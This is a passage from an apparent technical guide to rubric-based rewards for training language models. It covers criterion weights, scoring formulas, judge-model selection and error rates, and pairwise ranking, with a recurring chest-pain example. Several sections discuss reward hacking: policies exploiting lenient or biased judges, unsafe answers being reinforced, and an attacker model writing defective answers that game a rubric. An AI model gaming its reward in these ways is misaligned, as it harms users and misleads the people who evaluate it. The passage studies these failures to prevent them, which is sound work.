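Most rubric writers choose a label and then a number. In PRBench, an expert picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range, on an overall scale from −10 to 10. Tkachenko and colleagues use three labels worth 5, 3 and 1.

As before, a rollout's score is the signed weights of the criteria it meets divided by the total positive weight. Take a new chest-pain rubric with four criteria:

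- urges urgent care (5)
- names likely causes (3)
- uses plain words (2)
- gives a wrong dose (−4)

The positive weights add up to 10. An answer that recommends urgent care in plain words scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but gives a wrong dose scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The denominator excludes the −4 because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, the best an answer can do on a fault is avoid it, which adds nothing to the sum. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, and a bad one can score below zero.

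Another common method gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Let *S* be the signed sum, *P* the total positive weight and *N* the total size of the negative weights. An answer that commits no faults gains *N*, and each fault it commits takes its own weight away again, so the numerator is *S* + *N*:

$$r = \frac{S}{P}, \qquad r' = \frac{S+N}{P+N} = \frac{P}{P+N}\,r + \frac{N}{P+N}$$

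*P* and *N* are the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the second score only rescales and shifts the first, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Here *P* is 10 and *N* is 4.

| Rollout | Signed sum | Divided by positive weight | With credit for avoided faults | Advantage (both methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: urgent care, plain words | 7 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| F: all three, but a wrong dose | 6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
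| G: likely causes, plain words | 5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| H: plain words, wrong dose | −2 | −0.2 | 0.14 | −1.47 |

The equivalence depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without that step, the second method shrinks every advantage, here by a factor of 10/14. Clipping scores also breaks the equivalence. PRBench clips its reported averages to between 0 and 1, but doing the same to each rollout would raise H's score to 0, the same as an answer with no content.

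The table also shows that the penalty for a wrong dose is too small. F gives the patient a wrong dose, but GRPO still reinforces it because its three good features outweigh the fault and H's low score lowers the average. If the fault's weight were −10, F would score 0 and its advantage would be about −0.15. The designer could also give no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a way for designers to test a rubric's weights. A panel of experts judges how necessary each criterion is, and the designer checks whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order. A negative correlation between the weights and the experts' judgments means that the rubric tends to give more weight to less necessary criteria.

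The wording of a criterion that describes a fault has to match the sign of its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the solubility of boric acid in which a criterion with weight −1 begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume". Under the signed formula, a judge that read this literally would take a point from every answer that avoided the mistake. In their training runs, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues worded faults as things to avoid and gave them positive weights, which amounts to the second method of scoring.

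### Testing the rubric on good and bad answers

A list of criteria can look sensible and still rank answers badly. Tkachenko and colleagues test their criteria by collecting five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, then asking the judge three times whether each answer meets each criterion. The "strong–weak edge" of a criterion is its pass rate among the strong answers minus its pass rate among the weak ones. Suppose all of the weak answers about chest pain meet the criterion "names likely causes", but only 40% of the strong ones do, because the rest go straight to telling the user to call an ambulance. The criterion's edge is −0.6, so the procedure deletes it, as it does any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

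The same measure picks the best of five draft rubrics. The procedure then looks for gaps, partly by having a model write an answer that meets every criterion and asking a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric what is missing. On HealthBench, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the finished rubrics scored 4.5% higher than one trained with the strongest competing method for generating rubrics. The measure relies on the strong model writing the better answer to each prompt. If strong models share a bad habit, such as excessive length, the procedure could delete the criterion that would correct it.

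A policy in training will also produce answers unlike any in the sample, and some will exploit loopholes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for these loopholes in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The grading model checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a separate model checks that the defect is real and harmful.
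3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. For a question about chest pain, the attacker might write an answer that recommends urgent care, names likely causes, uses plain words, and gives no wrong dose, but tells the patient to drive to the hospital alone. This answer would score 1.0, so the rubric would need a criterion about getting to the hospital safely.

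Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality on nine sets of paired answers, counting how often the better answer scored higher. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The attacker has to write an actual bad answer, because when it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair. The rubrics hardly grew (in one case from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so the gain came from better criteria.

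The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The margins were often narrow, and the weakest policy gained the most. On one test that adjusts for answer length, its win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the strongest policy's rose from 40.0% to 42.4%.

RubricArmor counts an attack only if the bad answer gets full marks. But training can reinforce a bad answer that merely outscores the other rollouts in its group, so RubricArmor will miss some loopholes that a policy could exploit. It also repairs the rubric before training, whereas other methods revise it while the policy learns.

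### Rubrics compared with a single mark

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether all this work is worthwhile. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with a reference answer, and used language models to turn the answers into rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

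The criteria were combined in two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted results. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge read the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The baseline judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

Implicit aggregation did best, with relative improvements over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Explicit aggregation makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly, but Gunjal and colleagues found its fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. The quality of the criteria still matters in implicit aggregation, because the judge is given them when it scores an answer.

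Part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because that model also graded the final test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing evidence of improvement, since those questions have an answer key.

In another experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which makes it possible to separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's.

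| HealthBench score after training | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives one mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge gives one mark after reading a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the judge reads the reference answer, and in the bottom row, the model that writes the rubric reads it. Either change alone added about eight points, and both together added twelve. So if good reference answers already exist, showing them to the judge gives much of the benefit, and a rubric adds about four more points.

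### Experts or models as authors

Physicians' rubrics did no better than the models' in the same experiment. Policies trained on HealthBench's own criteria scored 34.8%, while those trained on rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer scored 35.9%. This 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much, because what appears to be the same method of using model-written rubrics scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments, 1.3 points higher than in this one.

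Without reference answers, the choice of model to write the rubrics made a fairly small difference. Gunjal and colleagues tried six, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Giving one of those models a reference answer helped more than replacing it with the best of the others. Rubrics still need expert knowledge, but a reference answer can supply it.

Models are weakest at writing criteria for faults. Removing those criteria from the model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing them requires anticipating how the policy will go wrong, which is hard to do from a reference answer. Reading some of the policy's answers first probably works better.

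People who revise a model's rubric tend to make it stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on the safety of AI agents, compared human-revised rubrics with model-written ones on 200 training examples. The revisions mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague, and they changed the scores modestly. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores from the human-revised ones by 0.115 on a weighted average, about the same as the 0.120 variation between rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote on separate attempts.

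Experts can also contribute judgments instead of criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work at the investment company Vanguard and train a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained why each one worked or failed. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria:

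- keeps the user's intent (0.35)
- keeps names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- is specific (0.25)
- is well formed (0.15)

Their procedure then compares the judge's scores with expert grades held back for the purpose, and training starts only after that check.

They blended the rubric score with an automatic measure of search results. With the automatic measure alone, the trained model found a passage containing the answer in its top three results for 71.9% of questions. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%. Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The paper's headline gain of about six points is over a model trained on a reward that recorded only a hit or a miss. That model did worse than searching for the user's original question, which also scored 71.9%. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show how well the method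 handles finance, but a two-point gain is reasonable for 100 expert grades.

### Criteria for one prompt or for all

Bansal and colleagues apply the same four criteria to every query, which makes sense because every prompt sets the same task. Generic criteria do much worse when prompts vary. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of criteria such as "response is concise" and found that it missed what individual prompts required. For example, the criterion "contains correct information" does little to help a judge decide whether a particular patient needs an ambulance.

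Zhang and colleagues at Amazon compared generic and query-specific criteria on a shopping assistant. Judged as a whole against an expert-written guideline, the assistant scored 55.1 for helpfulness after training on rule-based rewards, 58.7 with generic criteria and 67.6 with query-specific ones. Using both kinds barely improved on that, at 67.8, but adding the generic criteria largely removed side effects of the query-specific ones, such as duplicate recommendations and invented product codes.

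Generic criteria work well for catching serious errors that could occur in any response. In a rubric for a medical assistant, "gives no wrong dose" could apply to every prompt, while "tells the user to seek urgent care" should apply only to prompts that describe an emergency.

### Questions too vague to grade

Sometimes a rubric is vague because the prompt is too broad. A request to "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that the designer can't list what they should contain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the designer should rewrite such prompts before writing the rubric.

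Rewriting a task carelessly can make it worse for training. One user asked, in rough English, what testosterone level is safe for men. A model made the question more specific by asking for the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, which the original task hadn't mentioned. One criterion then required the exact figure from the guideline, and another required the answer to cite the guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so they gave GRPO no training signal.

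QUBRIC first extracts the key points a good response should contain from four strong models' answers. It then builds a realistic scenario whose answer depends on one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter's unusually high test result. Its criteria included ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. This time, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the four answers.

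A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's and looking for what the policy left out. A final filter keeps only prompts that the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

| Training | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
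| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| Criteria written without the policy's answer | 71.1 |
| No difficulty filter | 69.7 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Training on rubrics for the original prompts made the policy worse. The paper attributes most of the gain to rewriting, but the filter matters about as much, since the gain disappears without it. The full method lowered the score on a test of strict formatting instructions by 1.7 points. It raised scores by an average of 6.3 points on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that didn't resemble the training data, though this result comes from a single run.

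QUBRIC would turn the chest-pain message into a case with an age, a medical history and pain that spreads to the arm, so that the right answer is clear. Real patients often leave those details out, and a good reply may need to ask for them while still urging the patient to get help. A medical assistant's training set should keep some of the original vague messages, with criteria that reward asking the right question.

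## Choosing and testing the judge model

In most open-ended tasks, a language model called the training judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in the rubric, and people read at most a tiny fraction of its verdicts. A run of 100 steps in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues needed about 96,000 graded rollouts. With around 12 criteria per rollout, that comes to over a million verdicts. It makes sense to measure the judge's mistakes before the policy starts learning from them.

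### Measuring a judge's errors

The test has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the policy that is about to be trained, and add some clearly good and clearly bad ones.
2. Get a trusted verdict on every criterion for every response, from experts or from a reference judge whose work experts have checked.
3. Have each candidate judge grade the same responses with the prompt and settings it would use in training.
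4. Compare the verdicts one by one.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests the safety of AI companions, compared three candidate judges with people by having both label 390 dialogues as safe or unsafe. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o, which made Claude Sonnet 5 the clear choice.

Choosing between judges is often hard because an overall agreement figure can hide different weaknesses. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied how models respond to users who disagree with them, compared two judges against 320 human labels. Both had an overall kappa of 0.67, but one was better at classifying what happened to the disputed claim (0.52 against 0.40) and the other at classifying the model's social strategy. In a test on 100 synthetic conversations, *Autorubric* found that Gemini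 3 Flash recognized 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts about length could produce overlong replies with almost no penalty. Agreement should therefore be reported for each criterion, or at least for each type of criterion.

### Why false positives matter most

A false positive is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and a false negative is the reverse. Suppose 100 rollouts answer the chest-pain question, and 40 of them tell the patient to call an ambulance now. Two judges each grade the rollouts on that criterion.

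| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (of 40) | 40 | 30 |
| Bad answers passed (of 60) | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the truth | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 25% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

F1 is a common metric that combines precision (the share of passed answers that deserved to pass) with recall (the share of deserving answers that passed). The judges have the same agreement score, and the lenient one has a higher F1, but it is still the worse judge to train on.

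Say the ten bad answers that the judge passes all tell the patient to call an ambulance if the pain is still there tomorrow. Training removes the 50 bad answers that fail, leaving 40 good ones and these ten. If both kinds earned the same total score, training would favor neither. But suppose the "tomorrow" answers score slightly higher on another criterion, such as a calm tone, and their number relative to the good answers grows by 10% each round. They make up half of the rollouts after about 15 rounds and 97% after 50. The judge passes all of them, so the score on this criterion is perfect even though nearly every patient is told to wait. The judge passed only 17% of bad answers when it was tested before training, but the policy no longer writes the mix of answers used in that test.

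The strict judge's errors mostly become less frequent during training. If the ten good answers it rejects say "ring 999" instead of "call an ambulance", the policy learns to use the second phrase, and its answers become somewhat less varied. False negatives do serious damage when the judge rejects every good answer the policy can currently produce, because every answer in the group then scores zero and the policy learns nothing from that criterion.

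For criteria that describe faults, the dangerous error is a false negative. If "gives a wrong dose" has a weight of −4 and the judge misses a wrong dose, the response scores four points too high. Errors that raise the score must be rare, so the test should count false positives on rewarded criteria and false negatives on penalized ones.

### Fifty-two candidates and twelve training judges

In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out whether this kind of testing predicts the result of training. They screened 52 models as judges of HealthBench answers written by Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The judges' agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%. They then used 12 of these judges to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and to train the largest policy on PRBench's law and finance tasks as well. Some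 runs never finished, mostly because of unstable services and cost.

Three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained policies, and the researchers averaged their scores. These judges can be wrong. Each pair agreed on 84% to 91% of verdicts, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Two specialists in rubric data checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a sample that small doesn't rule out a 5% error rate.

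These are the HealthBench results for eight of the twelve judges. The agreement figures come from hard questions, and the mixed set combines hard and ordinary ones.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | 8B policy, hard | 8B policy, mixed | 1.7B policy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
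| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.46 | not available |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A judge's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train. GPT-oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but trained a clearly worse policy on the mixed set. Qwen3 Next 80B was 16 points behind GPT-oss 20B on agreement, but its policy did slightly better.

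This is probably partly because agreement counts every verdict equally, while GRPO's advantages are unaffected by errors that change every score in a group by the same amount. If a judge wrongly credited all four chest-pain answers with asking the patient's age, it would make four errors and change no advantage. But a single error, such as denying answer D credit for mentioning emergency services, would put D below C. A designer can test for this by grading whole groups of rollouts with both the candidate and the reference judge, then comparing the advantages instead of the verdicts.

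The measurements are also noisy. The screening set had only about 110 criteria, so an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of at least seven points, and most candidates scored between 78% and 87%. The researchers did not repeat the training runs with different random seeds under controlled conditions, so a gap of 0.02 between two policies may be due to chance.

Agreement is still worth measuring because it identifies very bad judges. LFM2 24B's agreement was close to chance, and the smallest policy collapsed when trained with it, with its average answer shrinking from 808 tokens to about one by step 49. The 8B policy did not collapse with the same judge and even improved on hard questions. Larger policies may therefore tolerate a noisier judge, but one run at each size is weak evidence.

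The collapse of the 8B policy trained with its own original version, Qwen3 8B, as the judge is harder to explain. Qwen3 8B looked like an ordinary judge, with 77% agreement and the same F1 on hard questions as Gemma 4 26B (0.76). Self-judging can't fully explain the collapse, because the 4B and 1.7B policies trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge also fell below their untrained baselines. Low precision doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3 235B was a less precise judge, yet the 8B policy trained with it scored 0.29 on hard questions. Plesner and colleagues leave the cause unresolved. Since no screening figure predicted this failure, it makes sense to do a short trial run and have a different judge grade the results.

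The researchers also checked which screening measures correlated with good policies. With the Qwen3 8B judge excluded, plain accuracy did best, explaining about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge. Self-consistency, meaning how often a judge repeats its own verdict, explained almost none. A judge can reliably repeat the same mistake. For the 8B policy alone, with the Qwen3 8B judge included, the false-positive rate explained about 4% of the variation in scores and the false-negative rate about 1%. This fits the argument about false positives only weakly, because the identity of the judge explained 43%.

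### Cheap judges and inaccurate judges

The paper bases its main argument for cheap judges on its results with Gemma 4 26B. Across the three subject areas, both difficulty levels and all three reference judges, the 8B policies trained with Gemma as the judge averaged 0.01 below the best available result and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the reference judges. A developer running Gemma on their own hardware could grade the 96,000 rollouts in about 14 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token, since Opus used only about four times as many tokens per answer.

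Picking the least expensive candidate judge with at least 80% accuracy was a worse tradeoff. It lost 0.027 on average and captured only 46% of the possible improvement on HealthBench's mixed set.

This seems to conflict with evidence that policies exploit weak judges. For example, Plesner and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which trained policies exploited their judges' biases. Much of the conflict disappears when price and accuracy are considered separately. In the screening, Gemma 4 31B agreed with Opus on 90.0% of verdicts and cost about three cents, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 82.7% and cost $1.06. Gemma is therefore both cheap and fairly accurate. LFM2 is also cheap but inaccurate, and it did the harm one would expect.

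The limits of what the experiment could detect explain the rest of the conflict. The runs were short, nobody looked specifically for exploited biases, and the reference judges may share some of the training judges' blind spots. Nobody trained a policy on a reference judge's verdicts, so an expensive judge might have produced an even better policy. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so it is only a good first candidate for a similar project.

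Whether a judge is good enough also depends on the policy being trained. On the mixed set, only three of eleven judges raised the 1.7B policy's score above its untrained baseline, and seven lowered it. On PRBench's finance tasks, GPT-oss 120B had 90% agreement, among the highest, but the policy trained with it scored 0.38, while most of the others reached 0.45. By the end of that run, 96% of the answers hit the 5,000-token limit. Answers cut off before their conclusions may have lowered the policy's score more than the judge's wrong verdicts did, although the paper doesn't establish this.

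### Criteria per call, reasoning effort and panels

A judge can check one criterion per call or several. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, makes a separate call for each, because when a judge sees several criteria at once, its assessment of one may influence its assessment of the others. However, every call then has to include the whole conversation again. Plesner and colleagues let the judges used in training check up to three criteria per call, which cut the average from 11.6 calls per answer to 4.3.

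For a strong judge, the loss seems small. Opus with three criteria per call and low reasoning effort gave the same verdict as Opus with one criterion per call and medium effort 95.5% of the time. Even when Opus repeated a grading under the same settings, its verdicts matched only 97.5% of the time, so random variation could account for a good part of the disagreement. Grading three criteria per call with low effort used roughly 8,000 tokens per answer instead of 21,000. A weaker judge might lose more, which the designer can check by running the test described above under both settings.

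Reasoning effort has no reliable effect across models. In the screening, the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B reached 74.5% agreement, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary version, but cost about 15 times as much. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B failed to return a verdict on 99.1% of the criteria within three attempts. Its recorded accuracy was 100%, based on the one criterion it answered, so it helps to check abstentions as well as accuracy when comparing candidates.

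Other additions help some judges and hurt others. *Autorubric* reports that showing Gemini 3 Flash five graded examples raised its accuracy on university chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings raised the same model's accuracy on the chatbot conversations by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of three different models matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while its best member matched 60.4%. The choice of model mattered far more. Under identical settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels and Llama 3.1 8B matched 19.4%. A panel multiplies the cost of every rollout, so most projects would do better to spend the money on a better single judge.

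### Source material that only the judge sees

Giving a judge more information can also make it more accurate. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the judge material from the scientific and technical documents the rubric is based on, but withholds it from the policy. The judge can then check an answer against a source instead of relying on what it learned in training, while the policy has to produce the content without a text to copy. The judge's parameters also stay fixed, so its standard doesn't drift during the run.

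The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way with GRPO. It earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics held back from training. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents. These gains are stronger evidence because the benchmark questions have definite answers, so a policy can't improve on them just by learning what the judge rewards.

In the chest-pain case, the judge would get the current emergency guideline along with the rubric, so it could check the answer against the guideline without having to work out which symptoms call for an ambulance. An outdated guideline would lead to consistent grading errors.

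### Grading the result with a second judge

Even if a judge does well in tests before training, a higher score from that same judge afterward is weak evidence that the policy has improved. *Autorubric* illustrates how a second judge can change that assessment. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from AdvancedIF, a collection of complicated instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward, and judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

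On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain. However, these figures come from step 25, which was the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the best checkpoint this way probably overstates the improvement.

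The developers then had both the original and the trained model write new answers, and GPT-5.4-mini graded them. The gain fell to 0.023, which could be chance (p = 0.24). The trained model may have learned Gemini's preferences, but the drop could also come from the new answers, since they changed along with the judge. Having both judges grade the same answers would have distinguished between these explanations and cost no more.

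### When no judge is good enough

All of this assumes that some candidate judge can recognize the quality being judged. That is doubtful for the task studied in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), picking the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

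Trusted verdicts were hard to get even here. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, but the rate was 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 comparisons, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

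The models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but only at maximum reasoning effort; at low effort it scored 48%. Its lead could be luck, since if 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But it did better with more effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time, which is some evidence against luck.

Two biases account for some of the failures. Swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which could not discuss the proposals with a colleague before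 answering.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

All 92 pairs were easy cases, though, because the filter had removed those the researchers found close. A policy trained to write proposals would soon produce close pairs. If screening gives results like these, choosing the top-scoring candidate judge doesn't solve the problem, because it may only have been the luckiest. The designer can look for narrower criteria that a judge can apply, such as whether the proposal names the measurement that would prove it wrong, and leave the overall verdict to people.

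## Scoring responses singly or against each other

A judge can grade each answer on its own or read two answers and pick the better one. Comparison avoids some faults of absolute scores, and most of the evidence for it comes from creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. But it needs more judge calls, and because some answer always wins, it can reward a bad answer when the others are worse.

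### Faults of absolute scores

Coarse absolute scales produce ties, as when chest-pain answers B and C both got 0.5. A finer scale breaks ties only if the judge applies the same standard in every call. To test this, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge grade eight rollouts for each of 500 prompts, four times over. The average variance in rewards between repeats was 0.026 when the judge scored each rollout separately and 0.016 when it ranked rollouts together. The two methods turn verdicts into rewards differently, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable.

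Inconsistent scoring does more harm as the policy improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe scores bunching in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In one group they examined, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. GRPO magnifies small differences in score, so which answers it reinforces then depends largely on chance.

Scores can also rise nearly to the top of the scale without the answers getting better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used absolute scores and a fixed rubric to train a small model to write fiction. The reward nearly reached its maximum, but an outside judge's preference for the trained model's stories over the original model's did not consistently increase.

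### Counting wins within a group

In pairwise reward, the judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group, and each rollout earns its share of wins:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

Suppose the judge prefers D to every other chest-pain answer, C to A and B, and B to A.

| Rollout | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: indigestion, antacid | none | 0 | −1.16 |
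| B: ten causes, doctor soon | A | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| C: ambulance, no reason | A, B | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| D: ambulance, warning signs | A, B, C | 1 | 1.16 |

The comparison breaks the tie between B and C. It takes six judge calls instead of four, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The second order is worth the extra calls because judges often favour a text for its position. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time.

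This reward depends only on the judge's ordering, so two judges who rank the answers identically produce the same advantages, even if they would have spaced their scores differently. But D may be only slightly better than C while B is far safer than A, and the reward still counts both gaps as a third of a point. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that the number of wins reflects the size of the quality gap, but if the judge never contradicts itself, every strict ranking of four answers gives the same four rewards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents, keeps some information about the size of the gaps by having the judge label each preference slight, clear or strong.

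*RRC* makes a better case for rankings. The researchers trained policies with a judge model built to compare pairs of responses. The score from such a judge is usually the probability it assigns to preferring a response over a reference response. Replacing that probability with rewards based on rankings raised the result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

### When preferences form a cycle

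A judge might prefer D to C for its reasons, C to B for its urgency, and B to D for its longer list of causes. If all three beat A, then B, C and D have two wins each, so each gets an advantage of 0.5 and A gets −1.5. GRPO then reinforces B's advice to see a doctor soon as strongly as D's advice to call an ambulance. In a group of only B, C and D, each would have one win, so all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

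Wang and colleagues resolve cycles by running the judge on each pair several times and choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, a method called the Kemeny rule. Suppose the judge votes five times on each pair, preferring D to C by 5–0, C to B by 4–1, and B to D by 3–2. The ranking D, C, B contradicts four of the fifteen votes, and every other ranking contradicts at least six. This would restore D to first place, but five votes on all six pairs in the group would take 30 calls to the judge.

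*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) was an early paper to use the share of wins as a reward. It treats cycles as a normal result of combining several people's judgments and looks for a "minimax winner", a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy would give answers B, C and D equally often. This might be fine for stories, but the patient should get D every time.

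### Comparing with one shared response

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 6 pairs for four rollouts to 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Jia and colleagues pick one rollout at random as a reference and compare the others with it, which takes only 15 comparisons for sixteen rollouts. Rollouts that beat the reference get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. They draw a new reference rollout each time because a fixed one would soon be too weak to challenge an improving policy.

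This method loses detail. If it draws C, D gets +1 while A and B both get −1, even though B is better than A. An unusually strong or weak draw can also give nearly every rollout the same reward. The researchers therefore discard a group of sixteen rollouts if its rewards add up to more than 9 or less than −9.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model this way and tested it on 211 of their own writing requests. Its score rose from 1.23 to 3.84, while a policy trained on a conventional reward model's scores reached 2.83. The conventional policy sometimes wrote gibberish, and on average about 22% of its output explained how good its answer was, compared with under 5% for the pairwise policy.

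The pairwise judge led to better training results even though it was less accurate on a test of creative writing preferences, where it agreed with the labels 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the conventional reward model. The runs also used different algorithms, so they can't show how much comparison itself helped. The advantage was much smaller when training began from a model that already wrote well. People compared 166 pairs of outputs from the policies trained from that model. They preferred the pairwise policy 28 times and the conventional policy 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal.

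*ArenaRL* more directly tests the methods that use less compute. It ranks groups of eight rollouts in several ways while training a travel-planning agent, then measures how often the agent's plans beat those of a strong model.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | 16.4% |
| One shared response | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
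| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

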